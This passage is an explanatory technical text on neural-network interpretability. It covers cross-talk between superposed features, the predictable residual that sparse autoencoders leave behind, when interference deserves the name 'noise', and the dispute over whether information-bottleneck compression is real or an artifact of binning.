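If an inactive feature has a readout of 0.62 on some review, the average readout over 1,000 repeats is also 0.62. A researcher who calculated a standard error from the repeats would get zero and might conclude that the measurement was perfect, although the feature's true value is 0.

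Averaging over different inputs can reduce cross-talk. Suppose 100 inputs share one active feature, and each input's other 19 active features are chosen at random. The standard deviation of the average cross-talk is then about 0.016, compared with 0.157 for a single input. This is one reason researchers can estimate a feature's direction by subtracting the average activations without the feature from the average with it.

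However, the method fails for features that occur together. If 90% of positive reviews contain the word "great", and the direction for "great" has a dot product of 0.3 with the sentiment direction, "great" adds 0.27 to the average sentiment readout for positive reviews. Collecting more reviews of the same kind does not reduce this amount.

Cross-talk can be useful when features occur together. Suppose that "the review is positive" and "the reviewer recommends the film" always occur together, and their directions have a dot product of 0.3. Each readout is 1.3 when the features are present and 0 when they are absent, so the overlap widens the gap from 1 to 1.3. Shi and colleagues describe small trained models in which correlated features help reconstruct one another in this way.

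A network can also reduce cross-talk, as the 50-neuron network did when its neurons learned to cancel leaks between features. Making the readouts smaller can also lower the total error. For example, five independent features that vary around zero with equal variance can be stored as a pentagon in two dimensions. Reading each feature along its own direction gives a total squared error of 7.5 times one feature's variance, while guessing zero for all five gives 5 times the variance. Multiplying every readout by 0.4 lowers the error to 3 times the variance, which is the lowest any linear readout can achieve.

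*Toy Models of Superposition* uses "noise" as another word for interference. In its models, adding a negative constant before the ReLU filters out small positive cross-talk. In the 768-dimension example, subtracting 0.5 from every readout and applying ReLU would set all but about 97 of the inactive features to exactly zero, but it would also lower the active features from about 1 to about 0.5.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

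A sparse autoencoder's residual is the difference between the real activations and the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. Researchers often call it "dark matter". If it were random noise, they could safely ignore it when explaining what the network does.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the residual is predictable. They took about 247,000 activation vectors from each of three language models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and used existing autoencoders to rebuild them. They then fitted linear maps that predict the residual from the original activations, and scored the predictions on held-out vectors. If the residual were random and independent of the activations, a linear map would predict almost none of it. Depending on the autoencoder, the fitted maps predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the residual's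 coordinates, on average, and 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length. Larger and smaller autoencoders also did badly on mostly the same tokens.

Making the autoencoder larger helps only up to a point. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of variance that autoencoders with W features leave unexplained:

0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317).

This gives about 31% for 16,384 features and 22% for a million. The curve never falls below 18.6%, but that limit is an extrapolation, and another kind of autoencoder might get below it.

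One likely reason for the floor is that an autoencoder limited to K features at a time cannot rebuild activity spread evenly over thousands of dimensions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves, for a simplified case with directions at right angles, that such an autoencoder captures at most a share on the order of K log k / k of activity spread evenly over about k dimensions. With K = 50 and k = 4,096, that limit is roughly 10%. The residual also depends on the autoencoder's training data. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), autoencoders trained on clinical text left a smaller residual than general-purpose ones, and less of it was linearly predictable.

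The residual also affects the model's predictions, which got worse when Engels and colleagues replaced activations in Gemma 2 9B with the rebuilt ones. They then added back either the linearly predictable part of the residual or the rest. Each repaired the damage roughly in proportion to that part's size, so neither was negligible. They also describe a dispute over how harmful these errors are. Wes Gurnee found that the errors damaged predictions more than random changes of the same size. In later studies, the difference disappeared when the errors were compared with changes in the direction from one real activation vector to another.

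Studies of circuits, the chains of features behind a behaviour, show the same dependence. Shi and colleagues report that in one study, removing the residuals from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. In another, Anthropic researchers used a relative of the sparse autoencoder, one that spans several layers, to trace paths of influence from input to output in an 18-layer model. They found that 39% of the influence, weighted by strength, ran through at least one residual.

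There is also evidence that some of the residual is harmful. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an autoencoder whose rebuilt activations gave better next-token predictions than the originals. Adding back the part of the residual at right angles to the directions that mattered for the prediction raised the loss by 0.33. That part acted like noise for next-token prediction, but it was repeatable and might matter for some other purpose, such as predicting later tokens.

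The size of the residual is therefore a poor guide to its importance. *ReSAE* (2026) reports autoencoders that explain less of the variance than standard ones but better preserve a model's predictions when they replace several layers at once. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tested how well the effects of changing individual features predict the effect of changing several together, using six autoencoders at one place in Gemma 3 1B. Across three behaviours, the share of unexplained variance was almost uncorrelated with two measures of error in these predictions (correlations of −0.11 to 0.03).

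Deleting or swapping a residual would test whether it matters for a particular behaviour. Calling it noise beforehand assumes the answer.

### When the word fits

"Noise" is the right word when someone can state a probability distribution for the disturbance and the analysis uses only properties that the disturbance has. Noise that a researcher adds on purpose meets this standard. If the researcher adds a random number with a standard deviation of 0.5 to a readout on every run, averaging 25 runs reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.1. Researchers sometimes add noise like this so they can estimate mutual information.

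Dropout also adds random noise while it is switched on. Suppose training switches off each unit with probability 0.1 and divides the outputs of the remaining units by 0.9 to compensate. A unit that would normally output 3 then outputs 0 on 10% of runs and 3.33 on the others. Its mean output is still 3, and the variance is 1. Dropout is normally off when the trained model is in use, so this noise is absent.

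Rounding to values spaced δ apart produces an error with a variance of δ²/12, if the exact values fall evenly between them. In the 768-dimension example, rounding every activation to the nearest 1/16 would add a variance of about 0.0003 to each readout, compared with 0.025 from cross-talk. Engineers call this error quantization noise, and the formula estimates its typical size well over many inputs. But ordinary rounding produces the same error each time an input is repeated, so averaging over repeats does not reduce it. Averaging would help only if the system rounded up or down at random, as some training methods do.

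When a model draws its next token at random, the √n rule applies to its answers. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, the share of correct answers in 100 independent attempts has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. With 400 attempts, it falls to 2.3. The randomness also affects the activations from the second generated token onwards, because the model reads its own output. A researcher comparing activations across runs can remove this variation by giving the network the same complete text each time.

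## Measuring mutual information between layers

To calculate mutual information in a network without random noise, researchers usually have to add noise or round the activations. That choice can determine the result, as it did in a long dispute over whether networks compress their inputs during training.

### The claim that networks fit first and compress later

The *information bottleneck*, a theory that Naftali Tishby and others published in 1999, describes how to summarise an input X for predicting a label Y. The best summary T minimises

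I(X;T) − β I(T;Y),

where β sets how much prediction matters compared with brevity. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, treated each layer of a network as such a summary. During training, they tracked each layer's information about the input, I(X;T), and about the label, I(T;Y).

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network had 12 binary inputs, giving 4,096 equally likely input patterns. It gave a yes-or-no answer, and its layers narrowed from 10 neurons to 2. The hidden neurons used the tanh function, which outputs values between −1 and 1. To estimate mutual information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins, replaced each activation with its bin number, and counted how often each combination of bin numbers occurred.

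Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 such networks from different random starts and got similar results. The layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over the following thousands of passes. They called this second phase compression and attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using small random batches of examples. They also argued that compression helps explain why networks do well on new data.

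### Why the curves should have been flat

In a deterministic network with continuous inputs and activations, the mutual information between the input and a layer is generally infinite. For example, a unit might output its input X unchanged, with X drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. Sorting the output into two equal bins gives 1 bit of information about X, four bins give 2 bits, and 1,024 bins give 10. The information grows without limit as the bins get finer, so the mutual information is infinite.

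With 4,096 possible inputs the information is finite, but it doesn't change. The entropy of the input is log₂ 4,096, or 12 bits. As Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out, a tanh layer gives every input a different activation vector for nearly all possible weights. The vector then identifies the input, so H(X|T) is zero and

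I(X;T) = 12 − 0 = 12 bits.

This holds for every hidden layer, even one with three neurons, both before and after training. The information about the label is also constant, at about 0.99 bits in this task, because each vector identifies its input and so provides as much information about the label as the input does. In exact arithmetic there is no fitting or compression phase, so both curves depend on the bins.

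Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) confirmed this in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* by repeating the measurement at the computer's full precision. Most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout. Only the smallest layers, near the output, lost any information, and only near the end of training, when some activations were so close to 1 or −1 that the computer rounded them to the same number.

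### One unit and three bin widths

A single tanh unit can produce both phases. Suppose the input is −3, −1, 1 or 3 with equal probability, and the unit multiplies it by a weight before applying tanh. The four outputs always differ, so the true information is 2 bits. The weight grows during training, as weights in tanh networks usually do.

| Weight | Outputs | Estimate with 4 bins | Estimate with 30 bins | Estimate with 200 bins |
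|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±0.10, ±0.29 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 0.5 | ±0.46, ±0.91 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 2 | ±0.964, ±0.99999 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |

With 4 bins, the unit appears to gain one bit of information and then lose it. With 30 bins, it appears to lose one bit without first gaining any, and with 200 bins, its information appears not to change. The apparent loss occurs because tanh saturates (flattens out), so large positive inputs all fall in the top bin and large negative ones in the bottom bin.

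Saxe and colleagues showed the same rise and fall for a unit with normally distributed inputs. When they repeated the measurement on the full tanh network with bins that were narrower near −1 and 1, the compression disappeared from most layers.

A ReLU unit's output has no upper limit, so larger weights spread the positive outputs over more bins. In the example, with bins of width 0.5, the estimate rises from 0 bits at a weight of 0.1 to 1.5 bits at a weight of 2. It can't reach 2 bits because the unit outputs 0 for both negative inputs, which is a real loss of information.

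When Saxe and colleagues trained the original network with ReLU instead of tanh, the hidden layers' information about the input rose and never fell. They found the same difference in larger networks that recognise handwritten digits. There they used a noise-based estimator, which treats each activation vector as if it had bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ. If d is the distance between the vectors for inputs i and j, the information is at most

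−average over i of log₂ (average over j of exp(−d² / 2σ²)).

For two equally likely inputs, this upper bound is nearly 1 bit when their vectors are 4σ apart and 0.32 bits when they are σ apart. The corresponding lower bound is 0.82 and 0.09 bits at the same distances. The estimate therefore falls as the vectors move closer, even though they remain distinct.

Saxe and colleagues also found that tanh networks compressed just as much when each update used all the training data, so the randomness of small batches did not cause the compression. Some networks did well on new data without compressing, and a tanh network trained on only 30% of the data compressed while overfitting.

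Networks can still discard information a task doesn't need. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. Its measured information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell while the network was learning the task, not in a later phase. Its total information about the input did not fall, so measuring only the total would have missed the change.

### Putting the noise inside the network

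Goldfeld and colleagues added a random number to the output of every hidden neuron, during training as well as measurement, so mutual information was finite and described the network as it ran. Small amounts of noise had little effect on accuracy. A digit-recognition network made about 50 errors without noise and 51 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, but about 2,200 when the standard deviation was 0.5.

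They then trained a version of the original tanh network with added noise of standard deviation 0.005. In the layer with three neurons, information about the input rose until the 28th pass through the data and began to fall around the 80th. Plots of the activations showed that the information fell because inputs with the same label were gathering into tight clusters, where the noise made them hard to tell apart.

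To check that clustering was responsible, Goldfeld and colleagues restricted the weights so that few neurons saturated. Tight clusters no longer formed, and the compression disappeared apart from small early fluctuations. Accuracy on new data was 98%, compared with 97% without the restriction. But a network of purely linear units, which cannot saturate, did form clusters and compress, so saturation is not the only cause of clustering.

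The entropy of the binned activations tracked the same clustering. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had therefore measured a real change in their networks, but not a loss of information about the input. Like the count of effective features, the binned estimate is better understood as measuring how widely activity is spread.

Even as a measure of clustering, the estimate can miss changes when the noise is large or the layer is wide. Large noise makes inputs in the same class indistinguishable before they cluster, so the estimate hardly falls when they do. In a wide layer, inputs can remain distinguishable even after they cluster. In the digit-recognition network, two bins per neuron still gave nearly every image its own combination of bins, so the estimate stayed at about log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, in every layer throughout training, although the distances between activations showed clear clustering.

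Noise-based estimates can also require a very large number of samples. Goldfeld and colleagues' theorem required 4 billion samples for an error of about 0.8 nats in the small network. They used 4 million after checking that adding more did not change the results.

### The reply, and an exact measurement

The dispute began during peer review. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022), in *Information Bottleneck*, recount that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby posted a response titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together". They accused Saxe and colleagues of estimating mutual information incorrectly and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression in their ReLU networks.

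*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Shwartz-Ziv, 2022) gives a fuller defence. It cites later studies that found compression in ReLU networks using other estimators, including Luke Darlow and Amos Storkey's study of large image classifiers. In another study, networks whose last layer compressed more tended to be more accurate on new data. Shwartz-Ziv argues that researchers can avoid the problem of infinite information by adding noise only for the measurement. He also argues that Saxe and colleagues' noise-based estimates failed because the noise stayed fixed while the size of the activations varied greatly.

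The last point is reasonable, but it means the result depends on how the researcher adjusts the noise. Some of the supporting evidence is also weaker than Shwartz-Ziv suggests. He lists Goldfeld and colleagues' ReLU networks among those that compressed, but Goldfeld and colleagues describe almost no compression in the ones they trained on the original task.

Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks in which every activation could take only 256 values (8 bits). Because the rounding was part of the network, they could calculate the mutual information exactly instead of estimating it.

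| Network | Where information about the input fell during training |
|---|---|
| Tanh, original task | Last hidden layer and output layer |
| ReLU, original task | Output layer only |
| ReLU, handwritten digits, narrowing to two neurons | Slightly, in the hidden layers |
| ReLU, handwritten digits, wider layers | Not in the hidden layers, which stayed at the maximum |

Both sides were therefore partly right, since compression can occur without any binning by the researcher but depends on the type of unit and the width of the layers. The network that narrowed to two neurons was about 90% accurate, while wider ones exceeded 95%. Lorenzen and colleagues conclude that even exact measurements of mutual information are of limited use for analysing such networks, because the networks lose so little information.

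### Where the question stands now

Recent papers mostly accept the criticism of the original measurements. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) agrees that compression in tanh networks was not a real change in information, and proposes a revised theory. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) attributes the conflicting findings to estimators that are highly sensitive to their settings. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) describes many earlier analyses as unreliable, even on whether a compression phase exists. It studies networks whose activations take only two values, where the information is always finite.

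Mutual information is also hard to estimate in large networks. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that one estimator designed for image networks could not handle layers as wide as those of standard image classifiers. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) introduces a faster way to estimate the entropy of activation vectors and applies it to models with 1 million to 12 billion parameters, including large language models.

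For language models, the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues lets researchers calculate the mutual information between the prompt and a layer's output exactly, without estimating it. If a researcher picks one of 100,000 different prompts at random, the last token's vector after any layer carries log₂ 100,000 bits (about 16.6) of information about which prompt it was. If estimates differ between layers or stages of training, the difference therefore normally reflects how the vectors are arranged, not how much of the prompt the model has kept.

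### Why later layers can seem to gain information

The data processing inequality, which rules out gaining information by processing a signal, also applies to layers. If a second layer T₂ receives everything it knows about the input from a first layer T₁, then for any label Y

I(Y;T₁) ≥ I(Y;T₂).

Someone who has T₁ learns nothing more about Y from T₂, so both layers together carry exactly I(Y;T₁) about Y. Both together must also carry at least as much as T₂ alone, which proves that I(Y;T₁) ≥ I(Y;T₂).

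Yet probes often predict a label more accurately from later layers than from earlier ones. The two facts are compatible because a probe measures usable information, which processing can increase. For the animal that had to turn left if two cues differed, random cues together carry 1 bit about the correct direction, but the best threshold on a weighted sum of them is right only 75% of the time. A later neuron that outputs 1 when the cues differ and 0 when they match also carries 1 bit, and a threshold on its output is always right.

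In a transformer, the inequality applies to the whole residual stream, meaning the vectors at all token positions together. One position can gain information from the others through attention, as the CLS token probably did in the network that counted shapes. A layer's own output can also contain information that the previous layer's output lacked, because both layers read from the stream.

Binned estimates can also violate the inequality. With four bins, the tanh unit with a weight of 2 seemed to carry 1 bit. If a second unit receives its output h and computes tanh(20h − 19.5), the second unit's outputs are about 0.46 for an input of 3, −0.22 for an input of 1, and nearly −1 for the other two. The same four bins give 1.5 bits for the second unit. As Saxe and colleagues explain, this can happen because the second unit receives the exact activation, not the binned one. In Goldfeld and colleagues'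 networks, the noise passes from layer to layer, so the inequality holds.

### What to report with an estimate

Measured mutual information depends on the input distribution. A layer that keeps every input distinct carries 12 bits about 4,096 equally likely inputs and 13 bits about 8,192, although the network is the same. Researchers should report how many inputs they used and how often each occurred.

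**The noise or precision.** The researcher should give the bin edges, the standard deviation of the noise or the number of bits per activation, and state whether the network itself runs with that limit. If it does not, even comparisons between equivalent networks can mislead. Suppose a unit multiplies an input with a variance of 1 by a weight of 1, and the researcher adds noise with a variance of 1 for the measurement. The information is

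½ log₂(1 + 1) = 0.5 bits.

Tripling the weight and dividing the next layer's weight by three leaves the network's output unchanged, but raises the information to ½ log₂(1 + 9), or about 1.66 bits.

A researcher who reports a mutual information estimate should name the estimator, the number of samples and whether the result is an upper or a lower bound. An estimate made by counting binned activations from N samples cannot exceed log₂ N bits, so a value near that limit may show only that the sample was too small. The researcher should also repeat the estimate with several bin widths or noise levels. When Goldfeld and colleagues varied the bin width for the original network, the curves approached a constant 12 bits as the bins shrank.
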